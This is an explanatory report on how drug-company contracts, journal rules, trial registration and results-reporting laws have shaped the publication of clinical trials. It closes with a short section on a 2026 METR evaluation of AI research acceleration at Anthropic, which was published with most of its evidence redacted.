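Authors also had to disclose the sponsor's part in designing the trial, collecting and analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it, or state that the sponsor had no part. Many of the editors would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for the trial and confirming access to the data and control over the decision to publish. An investigator who had signed away those rights could not truthfully make that statement.

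Editors could ask to see the contract. The new guidance encouraged but did not require them to read protocols and contracts before accepting a paper.

The sponsor kept only the right to a review period of about 30 to 60 days for patent filings, because in many countries publishing an invention first can destroy the right to patent it. Four years of complaints, like those from Boots, would not have qualified as review. The sponsor could impose no other obstacle, "direct or indirect", to publishing the full results, including any that might hurt its product.

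The editorial was firmer than the guidance printed with it. The editors wrote in the editorial that they "will not" publish such studies, but under the guidance, editors "may choose not to consider" them. There is good reason to allow some discretion, because a literal reading of the editorial would have barred JAMA from publishing Dong's paper. She had done the study under a consent clause, and refusing it would have helped Knoll. But discretion also lets an editor accept an exciting trial despite a bad contract, and readers may never find out.

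### A condition set from outside the contract

The editors had no legal power over trial contracts, but they controlled what was published in the journals doctors read. Companies wanted their trials published there, partly because the articles help sell drugs. A *gatekeeper* like this can influence a contract without signing it, by offering something valuable only to people who have agreed to certain terms.

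The rule works because the company has to sign the contract before it knows how the trial will turn out. Suppose a paper in a leading journal would be worth $50 million to the company if the drug works, and a veto over publication would be worth $20 million if it doesn't. If the company thinks the drug has a one in two chance of working, the paper is worth $25 million and the veto $10 million, so it should give up the veto. If it thinks the chance is only one in five, the paper is worth $10 million and the veto $16 million, so it should keep the veto. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the rule is weakest for the trials most likely to fail. The rule also assumes that editors would find out about a veto, since a company that could hide one could keep it and still publish in a leading journal.

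The rule also gave investigators a better argument. Before 2001, a researcher who objected to a consent clause could only appeal to the company's goodwill, and the company could take the trial to another hospital. Afterwards, she could point out that the clause might keep the trial out of the leading journals whichever hospital ran it. A handful of journals could have much the same effect as the common standards Rennie wanted, which would have required well over a hundred medical schools in the United States alone to agree.

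A journal's refusal to print a paper does not deter a company that doesn't want it printed, so the rule could help with a trial like the unpublished antidepressant studies only if the contract had already left someone free to write it up. ICMJE later tried to close this gap by requiring companies to register their trials in advance.

### Competition from contract research organisations

The editors were also worried about who was running the trials. A *contract research organisation* is a company that runs trials for drug companies for a fee. In 2000 these organisations received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States, and academic researchers received 40%. The editors cited an estimate that bringing a drug to market cost about $500 million on average, and contract organisations did the work more cheaply and with "fewer hassles" than academic researchers.

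Universities that wanted industry-funded trials had to compete on contract terms as well as price. According to the journal editors, this let sponsors offer contracts that gave investigators little say in the design, no access to the raw data and a limited part in interpreting the results.

If only one university insisted on better terms, it might lose the trial to a contract research organisation, whose staff have no academic duty to publish. The journals' rule partly avoided this problem because it applied to the manuscript, regardless of who had recruited the patients. But it could not give these organisations a motive to publish, and a sponsor could still hire one to run the trial and then find a professor to be the lead author.

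### What medical schools agreed to

Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002 to see how well their contracts met the new standard. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) reports that, at the median school, 1% of contracts guaranteed that authors could see all the data from a multicentre trial. About 40% addressed editorial control of the manuscript, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication.

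Schools that coordinated a whole trial did better, with access to all the data in 50% of contracts. Most of the other contracts at least gave the school access to data from its own patients. The senior author, Robert Califf, did not think this was enough, because one site almost never has enough patients for a statistically significant result.

These figures are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the rule, because the interviews began about two months after the editorial and most of the contracts had probably been signed before it. They also show how weak the schools' position was. Schulman said the institutions felt "almost powerless in these contracts", according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds*.

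In a 2004 survey by Michelle Mello and colleagues, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, about 85% of schools said they would refuse a sponsor's veto. The difference between this figure and Schulman's 1% doesn't show that the rule worked quickly, because Schulman asked what schools' contracts contained, while Mello asked research offices what they would accept. The questions also covered different terms, since a contract can lack a veto and still give the investigator no right to the full dataset. Officials may also describe their school's policy as stricter than it is in practice when a large grant is at stake.

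### Danish protocols before and after the rule

Trial documents are better evidence than surveys of officials. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared 44 industry trial protocols from 1994–95, before the rule, with 44 from 2004, after it. Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post on the same study, gives the 2004 percentages. The later Danish study by Paludan-Müller and colleagues adds a third period and counts only trials where a company was the main or only sponsor.

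| Trials approved | Number of trials | Any limit on publication | Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) | 22 (50%) |
| 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) | 27 (61%) |
| 2012–13 | 32 | 29 (91%) | At least 19 (59%) |

Chance could easily explain the rise from 50% to 61% in samples this small, so contracts may not have got worse. But there is no sign that they improved, even a decade after the editorial. Nearly all the trials in the 1994–95 group had multinational sponsors, so the findings are unlikely to be specific to Danish companies.

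The 91% figures overstate the rule's failure because they include the kind of review windows that the editors had expressly allowed. The last column is closer to what they prohibited, but it isn't an exact match, since a company can own the data and still give the investigators a full copy. The full 2012–13 sample shows a clearer conflict with the rule, as investigators in 13 of the 42 trials had to follow the sponsor's comments on a draft.

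In 22 of the 42 trials, investigators could not publish for a set period. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a contract may fairly make individual hospitals in a multicentre trial wait for the main paper, because publishing parts of the trial separately can be confusing. They think any such limit should have an end date.

Disclosure improved somewhat. None of the papers from the 1994–95 trials mentioned the sponsor's powers, and none stated that the investigators had all the data or could submit without the sponsor's approval, as Health Care Renewal points out. Kasenda and colleagues, who studied protocols from 2000 to 2003, found that 98 of 388 articles, about a quarter, mentioned a publication agreement. But of the 268 papers from trials whose protocols described an agreement, 197 didn't mention it.

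Their figures also allow a rough check on whether restrictive terms prevent publication. When the company could review or reject a manuscript, 61% of trials led to a journal article, compared with 72% when it could not. The second group has only 39 trials, most of them sponsored by the investigators themselves, so the gap could be due to chance or to other differences between the trials. Nobody asked the investigators whether a company had used its powers.

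### Trials in the journals that made the rule

The rule was most likely to work in the journals that announced it. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) examined the 200 most recent late-stage trials, as of April 2017, that were entirely industry-funded, had at least one academic author and had appeared in a leading general medical journal. All but seven came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* or *JAMA*.

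In 144 of the 200 papers, the authors declared that all of them, or at least some of the academics, had access to the data. Only nine of those papers specified what kind of data. In one, the academics could see summary data for all patients but individual records only for patients at their own institution. Readers of the other 135 papers couldn't tell whether "access" meant partial access like this or access to the whole database.

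The team also surveyed the lead academic authors, and 80 of the 200 answered. Of these, 63 said they had access to the entire dataset, and 56 said they had used it. Three reported that the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly minor. Most said they would work with the same company again. Eight volunteered that their contracts let the company review the paper but not veto it, which is roughly what the editors had asked for in 2001.

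This is encouraging, and very different from what Dong went through. But the survey covered only published authors, so it would have missed anyone whose sponsor had blocked publication altogether. In the full sample, 83% of lead authors also had other financial ties to the company and may have been inclined to see the relationship favourably. One respondent mentioned a further report that the sponsor had not approved.

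Companies still did most of the analysis. They helped analyse 73% of the trials, while academic authors helped analyse 40%. In about half the trials, no academic author was involved at all. Contract research organisations helped report 62% of the trials. Academics did everything without the company or a contract organisation in only eight of the 200 trials.

The papers were also sometimes inaccurate about who had done what. In five of the 73 trials where Rasmussen and colleagues could compare the two accounts, the paper stated that the lead author had access to the data, but the lead author denied it in the survey. Ten of the 80 respondents said that company or contract staff whom the paper did not name had worked on the analysis or the writing. An earlier study of trials in *The Lancet*, which Rasmussen's team cites, found a similar mismatch. In 64 of 69 trials, the paper indicated that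 at least one academic author had access to the data, but 67 of the 69 protocols did not mention this. An editor who relies on a signed statement is unlikely to notice such problems, so there is good reason to read the contract as well.

### Who counts as an author

ICMJE also decides who may be called an author, and this affects how much control a company has. An author must meet four criteria, which the Council of Science Editors quotes in full:

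1. The person made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. The person drafted the paper or revised it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The person approved the final version.
4. The person agreed to be accountable for the whole work, meaning that he or she will see that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

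These criteria exclude a professor who only lends a famous name. But the third gives every author a say over the final text, including authors who work for the sponsor. Company employees co-authored 173 of the 200 tris in Rasmussen's sample, and six of the eight whose lead authors had said that the company could not veto the paper. Rasmussen and colleagues consider employee authorship an indirect right of approval for the company.

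Requiring approval from a company employee who is a coauthor gives the company less control than a consent clause. If the employee refuses to approve the text, the academics can in principle remove that person's name and publish without it, provided they have the data and the contract allows it. In practice, a professor who wants to keep working with the company may well change the wording instead.

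### The 2026 revision

The ICMJE revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom in January 2026 and added a section on authors' access to data (ICMJE 2026). Under the revised guidance, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When company and academic researchers work together, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Contracts for sponsored research should expressly provide for this access, and editors may ask which authors had it.

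In *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, ICMJE previously told authors that they "should avoid" agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. The annotated text changes "should" to "must", which probably turns this advice into a requirement.

The new section deals with some of the vagueness that Rasmussen's team found, because an author who has seen only the company's summary tables has not accessed the primary data. But it is less demanding about data analysis than the 2001 editorial, in which the editors wanted contracts to make the researchers responsible for the analysis. Under the new section, it is enough if one academic can participate.

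### The industry's own guidelines

Companies and the writers they hire have a parallel set of voluntary guidelines, sponsored by a professional society for people who plan and write medical publications. *Good Publication Practice for Communicating Company-Sponsored Medical Research* (Battisti, Wager and colleagues, 2015) is the third edition, which a 2022 version has replaced. Of the 94 reviewers who commented on its draft, 75 worked in the drug or device industries, for communications agencies or as freelance writers, and three were academics or researchers.

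Much of what they agreed on is sensible. They agreed that companies should report the results of all clinical trials, which goes further than the 2001 rule because the editors could only set conditions for papers submitted to them. They also agreed that everyone's rights and responsibilities should be in writing, ideally when the research starts, and that the sponsor's role should be fully disclosed.

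The third edition, however, promised authors access only to "relevant aggregated study data", which means totals and averages instead of individual patients' records. Authors can write a paper from aggregated data, but they need the individual records to check the results. Lagakos could recalculate the viral loads of the 250 Remune patients by the planned method because he had their individual results. With only the company's averages for each visit, he would have had to trust how it had handled missing blood tests.

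### The case that the rules still allow commercial control

In *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, Alastair Matheson (2016) went through ICMJE's recommendations section by section and concluded that a company could follow them and still control the trial and the article. In his account, the company designs the study, owns and analyses the data, and plans the paper. A commercial writer drafts it, and academics revise it, approve it and are listed first as authors. Readers learn about the company's role from the small print. The academics do real work, so they aren't fake authors, but if they declined, the company could find others and publish much the same paper.

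Matheson knew the business well, having worked in drug marketing for much of the previous two decades, including as a ghostwriter. He also took a side, later testifying as a paid expert against a drug company. Yet he wrote that medical literature would be considerably worse without the rules.

Matheson's objection to commercial writers is more debatable. JAMA editors Rennie and Annette Flanagin had answered a similar complaint in 1995, arguing that many scientists need help with writing and that journals should disclose such help, not prohibit it. Matheson replied that choosing what to emphasise is intellectual work, and that a writer paid by the company knows which emphasis will sell the drug. He wanted journals to list such writers as authors, which would at least tell readers more, though the company would still choose the writer.

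His criticism about data was better supported. ICMJE required only that academic authors could have access to the full dataset if they asked, not that they had looked at it or that there had been an independent analysis. Rasmussen's figures on who did the analysis, published two years later, support his criticism. He wanted contracts to give senior academic authors the complete database, with names removed, to keep at their own institutions and analyse however they liked. The 2026 section does part of what he wanted, but a company can still own the data, run the analysis and let one professor participate.

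### Who enforces the rule

Many journals copied the rule. ICMJE's guidelines covered more than 500 journals in 2002, according to Duke Health, and nearly 2,000 by the time Matheson was writing. Even the Journal of Herbmed Pharmacology, which did not sign the editorial, tells authors that it may ask for a signed statement on access to data. But a journal can easily copy the wording without applying it. ICMJE (2017) acknowledged that it had no authority to monitor or enforce what other journals did, and in May 2025 it stopped listing the journals that claimed to follow its recommendations.

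Leading journals themselves benefit from publishing industry trials. The Council of Science Editors cites a study of six major journals in which publishing such trials was associated with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Companies also buy reprints of favourable articles to give to doctors, and these sales made up a substantial part of total income for some of the journals. An editor who rejects a large trial because of its contract may therefore lose citations and money, and a rival journal may then publish the trial without asking about the contract.

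## Trial registration and the legal duty to report results

The 2001 rule did not help doctors who didn't know that a trial existed. *Registration* means entering a trial in a public database before it begins, so that outsiders know about it and its planned outcomes whatever the results. Leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. The United States, the European Union and Britain have since made posting the results a legal duty as well.

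### How to read a register

The largest register is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. It listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The sponsor, or sometimes the investigator, fills in an online form. The eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), the US government's online text of its reporting rule, lists the fields. They include the disease, the treatment, the number of groups, how the trial assigns patients to them, and who will not know which treatment each patient gets. The entry also includes the primary and secondary outcomes, a completion date, and the company or person responsible for it. Each entry then gets a number that later papers can cite.

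ICMJE wants trials registered before the first patient enrols. US law allows 21 days after that, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. In most trials nobody could learn much in three weeks, so the delay probably does little harm. Sponsors can edit an entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

A reader can use the register to find missing trials. She searches for a drug, picks out the trials that finished more than a year or so ago, and looks for their results on the register and in journals. Suppose she finds two published trials with 200 patients each, both favourable, and three finished trials with 400 patients each and no results. She can't tell what those three found, but she knows she has results for only a quarter of the patients, so she should trust the published result a good deal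 less.

She can also check for *outcome switching*, where a paper presents a different main result from the one its authors planned. If the entry names pain at 12 weeks as the primary outcome and the paper leads with pain at 4 weeks, the authors should explain why, and there may be a good reason. This check works only if the entry is specific. An entry that lists only "pain" would fit either result, measured on any scale.

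### The journals succeed where a 1997 law had failed

A 1997 US law already required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. It set no penalty, and many companies ignored it or left out important details.

In September 2004, three months after New York sued GSK over paroxetine, the ICMJE editors announced that they would require trIal registration as a condition of publication in their journals. Trials that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before enrolment began, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

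Deborah Zarin, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and her colleagues Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide (2005) measured the effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. In those five months the number of registered trials rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, and the share of industry entries that named the treatment only in vague terms fell from 10% to 2%. But companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of their new entries, and many of the outcomes they did enter were too vague to check a paper against.

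The response was much faster than the response to the 2001 rule on contracts. One likely reason is that registering a trial was a smaller concession for companies than giving up a veto over publication, since it mainly revealed to competitors what they were testing. Even a company that thinks its drug will probably fail has reason to register, in case the drug succeeds and a leading journal wants the paper. Registration is also easier for editors to check, because they can look up a number in a minute but have to ask for a contract and read it.

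The policy did not require anyone to report results. A company could register a trial and, if it disliked the outcome, leave the results unreported, although the entry would still show that the trial had taken place.

### Papers that did not match the register

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) covers 323 trials of treatments for heart, joint and digestive diseases that leading journals published in 2008. Only 147 (46%) were adequately registered, meaning that the sponsor had entered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. Another 89 were not registered at all. Many editors were therefore not enforcing the policy three years after the deadline.

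Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) had a primary outcome in the paper that differed from the one registered. Mathieu's team could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. If the changes had been random, the split would have been closer to even.

A few years later Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at Oxford, tried correcting such papers as they came out. His team read every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and described the results in *COMPare* (2019). They compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial if it was public, and otherwise with the trial's entry in the register. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new.

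The team found problems in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, whose editors had helped write the registration policy, published none.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which did publish the letters, argued with some justification that register entries are often sketchy or out of date, so a mismatch can reflect poor record-keeping more than a dishonest paper. Some of the missing outcomes may also have been due to appear in a second article. The figure of 58 out of 67 is therefore a poor estimate of how many papers misled their readers. But readers can't tell on their own which mismatches are innocent, and a short published explanation from the authors would usually have settled the question.

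*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found mismatches in the results too. In 74% of the large late-stage trials it examined, all published in high-impact journals in 2016 and 2017, at least one result in the paper differed from the one on the register. One discrepancy in a long article may be trivial, so this figure is more a sign of carelessness than a measure of bias.

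### Did registration make trials more honest?

If registration stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome afterwards, fewer trials should appear to succeed. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

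This doesn't show that registration works, though people often cite it as proof. Researchers had registered all the later trials and none of the earlier ones, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Doctors had become better at treating heart disease, for example, which left a new drug less room to help, much as better HIV drugs left the Remune trial with few events to compare. Journals had also started to ask for fuller reports of how authors ran their trials. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first.

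About half the later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to pick the main result at the end, the later success rate could have been close to the earlier one. So registration probably explains some of the drop, but nobody can tell from these 55 trials how much. The trials are also weak evidence about companies, because a public funder paid for them and industry money made no clear difference to the results.

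### The American duty to report

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 widened the legal duty to register trials. For many trials it also required *results reporting*, which meant posting summary results in the register by a deadline. But sponsors and regulators disagreed about which trials the Act covered. The US health department settled most of this disagreement only in 2016, when it issued a detailed regulation known as the Final Rule. The rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later, more than ten years after Congress passed the Act.

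The rule covers controlled trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates. It excludes small feasibility studies of devices and phase 1 trials, which are small early studies that mostly test whether a drug is safe enough to keep testing. Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov therefore fall outside the rule.

The duty to report normally belongs to the sponsor. A sponsor may pass it to the principal investigator, but only if that person controls the data and has the right to publish the results. This prevents a company from barring a researcher from publishing and then blaming her for not reporting. Dong's contract for the Synthroid study, for instance, would have made her ineligible to take on the duty.

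Results are due one year after the trial collects its last data on the primary outcome. The same deadline applies if the sponsor stops the trial early, so a company like Apotex could not avoid reporting by ending a trial. The sponsor must post tables of results, including side effects, along with the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which would have helped Le Noury's team reanalyze Study 329.

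Sponsors of unapproved products can ask for more time. According to guidance from the National Library of Medicine, the sponsor must certify that the FDA had not approved the product for any use before the trial's completion date, that development will continue, and that it is seeking approval or "may at a future date" seek it. A similar certificate exists for new uses of approved products. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that these certificates can postpone the results for up to two further years. If a trial finished on 1 March 2024 and the sponsor filed on the last possible day, the results would be due by 1 March 2027, or within 30 days of FDA approval if that came sooner.

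The certificate is a reasonable compromise. Early results can help a company's competitors, and doctors need them less while they can't prescribe the drug. Nearly any company can say that it may seek approval one day, but the delay ends on a fixed date whatever the results. Boots and Knoll held up Dong's paper for twice as long as the rule now allows in total.

The Final Rule also exempted trials of unapproved products that finished before January 2017. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the Act did cover trials from 2007 to 2017 if the FDA later approved the product. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the main public tracker did not account for the ruling, so its count of missing results was probably too low.

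### The European and British rules

European rules required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end and set a deadline of December 2016 for older trials. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that results had been posted for about half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

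A stronger law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, began to apply in 2022. It requires a summary of the results and a second summary for lay readers, as the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) sets out. Both go on a new European register, normally within a year of the trial's end. The agency runs the register, but the national regulators in 30 countries hold the power to punish sponsors.

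Britain left the EU before the regulation applied and had no equivalent for some years. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had been completed more than 13 months earlier and had no summary results there. US law covered four of them. According to the same study of UK universities, no European or British law required results for the rest, although World Health Organization guidance did.

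Since 28 April 2026, new British regulations have required sponsors of medicines trials to register the trials publicly and publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the end of the trial. Nobody can yet say how well this works, because the first summaries aren't due until April 2027. The regulations don't cover trials of surgery, talking therapies or most other treatments that aren't medicines.

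### How many sponsors comply

The best study of the American law is DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and used the definitions in the Final Rule to identify the 4,209 trials whose results were due. They excluded another 666 whose sponsors held delay certificates. For Europe, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials whose results fell due under the new regulation.

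| Trials due | Total | Reported on time | Reported late | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 4,209 | 1,722 (41%) | 964 (23%) | 1,523 (36%) |
| European Union, 2026 | 234 | 116 (50%) | 20 (9%) | 98 (42%) |

The European figures are early. The new register holds more than 8,400 trials, and the first to finish are probably not typical, since many must have been short or stopped early. Till Bruckner, who led the study, is not a neutral observer, because he also runs TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. But the European Medicines Agency did not dispute his findings, and replied that where results are missing, the sponsor has not met its legal obligation.

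Some European sponsors had uploaded files with almost nothing in them. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that left out data for a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In a few cases they couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited anyone. The European register accepted any PDF, and apparently no regulator had checked the contents. The American register is better in this respect, because sponsors submit results in a set format and staff check them before they appear.

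DeVito and colleagues found that companies were better than other sponsors at reporting the results of American trials on time. After adjusting for differences between the trials, they estimated that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. The missing trials are therefore probably not mostly failures that drug companies want to hide, although the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in 2026 that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

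Neglect therefore seems to explain much of the problem. A big company has staff to meet such deadlines, while a professor with one small trial may not know that the law applies to her, and gains little for her career by posting a disappointing result. (Half the trials in the sample had 57 patients or fewer.) Once a trial was overdue, however, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some of these companies may have gone out of business, but others may have chosen to withhold their results.

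The American record has improved since. In spring 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of trials highly likely to fall under the law had no reported results, and an independent tracker put the share at 21.5%, compared with 36% in 2019. Part of the drop may be because sponsors of old trials have had several more years to catch up. The drop also doesn't show that more trials report on time.

The law seems to have worked best for drugs that reach the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials supporting drugs approved for psychiatric and neurological conditions between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the Act's requirements and for all 41 trials subject to them. Of the 29 older trials without positive results, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading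 interpretation. Only six of the newer trials lacked positive results, and journals published all six, one with a misleading interpretation.

That is encouraging, though six trials are very few. If the Act had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. Companies seeking approval also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, while a company that has abandoned a drug has much less reason to do so.

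### Nineteen years without a fine

The FDA can fine a sponsor that doesn't report. The US health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets the maximum at $15,107 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 a day if the sponsor hasn't corrected them within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year beyond those 30 days could owe about $5.5 million for a single trial. That is small compared with the sales of a successful drug, but few universities or small companies would risk it.

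According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement, the agency first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then reviews the case again. If it finds a violation, it can send a notice of noncompliance, and only then can it impose the daily fine. It sent its first notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the Act passed. By July 2026, its public list had eight names, including two individual doctors and several small companies, and listed no fines.

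Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, updated in November, states that the FDA had still not imposed any fines.

The threat of a fine may work even though the FDA lists none, because a sponsor can avoid a fine by posting its results promptly after a notice. The FDA lists response letters for six of the eight cases, so the notices may well have worked. But in March 2026 the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, and in over five years it had sent notices about only eight. A sponsor who knew those numbers could reasonably expect no penalty for failing to report.

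The FDA's main difficulty is that it often can't tell from the register whether the law covers a trial, so staff have to go through the files one by one, which is slow. The agency has also been reluctant to commit to fines. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines formally petitioned it to impose them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

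On 30 March 2026 the agency sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to check whether they had met their obligations. TranspariMED had suggested this, and Bruckner expects it to produce hundreds of missing results. But Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who was behind the petition, worried that the messages might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the agency should impose fines.

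Bruckner may be right that reminders are a good first step, because much of the problem is neglect. Six national regulators in Europe had earlier begun to prompt sponsors for missing results, and RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful". But a reminder can't do much about a company that knows the rule and has decided to hide a failed trial. Only a credible threat of a fine larger than what the company would lose by publishing could change its mind.

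### Trackers and funders

The FDA doesn't publish a running count of who has complied, so Goldacre's team at Oxford keeps one. Its FDAAA TrialsTracker website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors, and compares the fines the US government could have collected with what it has collected. The team built a similar site for the older European register.

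The trackers depend on a rule in American law that makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. If a trial looks overdue only because the sponsor entered the wrong date, the sponsor has still broken the rules. An outsider can therefore identify most violations from public data alone. However, the register keeps a few of the deciding facts confidential. DeVito and colleagues left out trials when such a fact would have settled whether the law applied, to avoid accusing anyone wrongly.

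Nobody has shown how many results were reported because of the trackers. DeVito's team found that the share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, a few months after they began collecting data, so a public ranking didn't fix the problem quickly. It may have helped more by giving campaigners and regulators a list to work from. The European Medicines Agency acted within weeks of Bruckner's study. By July 2026 it was emailing sponsors when their results fell due and showing each national regulator which of its trials were missing results, according to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*.

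Funders can apply pressure more directly by withholding money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted a policy alongside the Final Rule that requires results from every trial it funds, including those the law leaves out, as *Second thoughts on the final rule* describes. But NIH has not always enforced reporting. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020 and found that 37 had reported late or not at all. NIH had kept giving new grants to some of the researchers responsible.

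A British programme that funds trials of treatments in the National Health Service did much better. It holds back part of each grant until the researchers submit their final report, and it has its own journal to publish it in. *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (2013) found that 98% of the programme's studies had led to a publication. These were public grants to researchers who mostly wanted to publish anyway, so the same method might achieve less with a company that is paying for its own trial. But the programme never had to find or prove a violation, because the researchers had to submit the report to get the rest of their money.

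## METR at Anthropic in 2026: an AI evaluation published with redactions

No funder can withhold money from an AI developer, and there is no journal that developers badly want to publish in, so what AI evaluators may publish depends mostly on the terms each developer accepts. For example, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying how far Anthropic's AI models speed up the company's own research, and published their assessment on 5 November. Anthropic did not block publication, but it removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative.

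The subject matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could shorten the time between model generations. Outsiders would have less time to notice a problem and respond to it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount, staff use of AI, and benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities). METR took no payment, as usual, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

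This was much more access than METR had for its previous job at Anthropic, a short summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's abilities. For that summary, METR (2026) worked mainly from benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, and could test the model for ten business days. In the autumn it also saw measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

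However, Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR therefore had to take Anthropic's scores for those models largely on trust.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through the evaluation, it cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but the company presumably had a fair idea of what the result would be. METR disclosed the cancellation to readers.

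### The finding and the missing evidence

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an unusually blunt *redaction statement*, an evaluator's published note on whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. According to the statement, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

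METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table was hard to write because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

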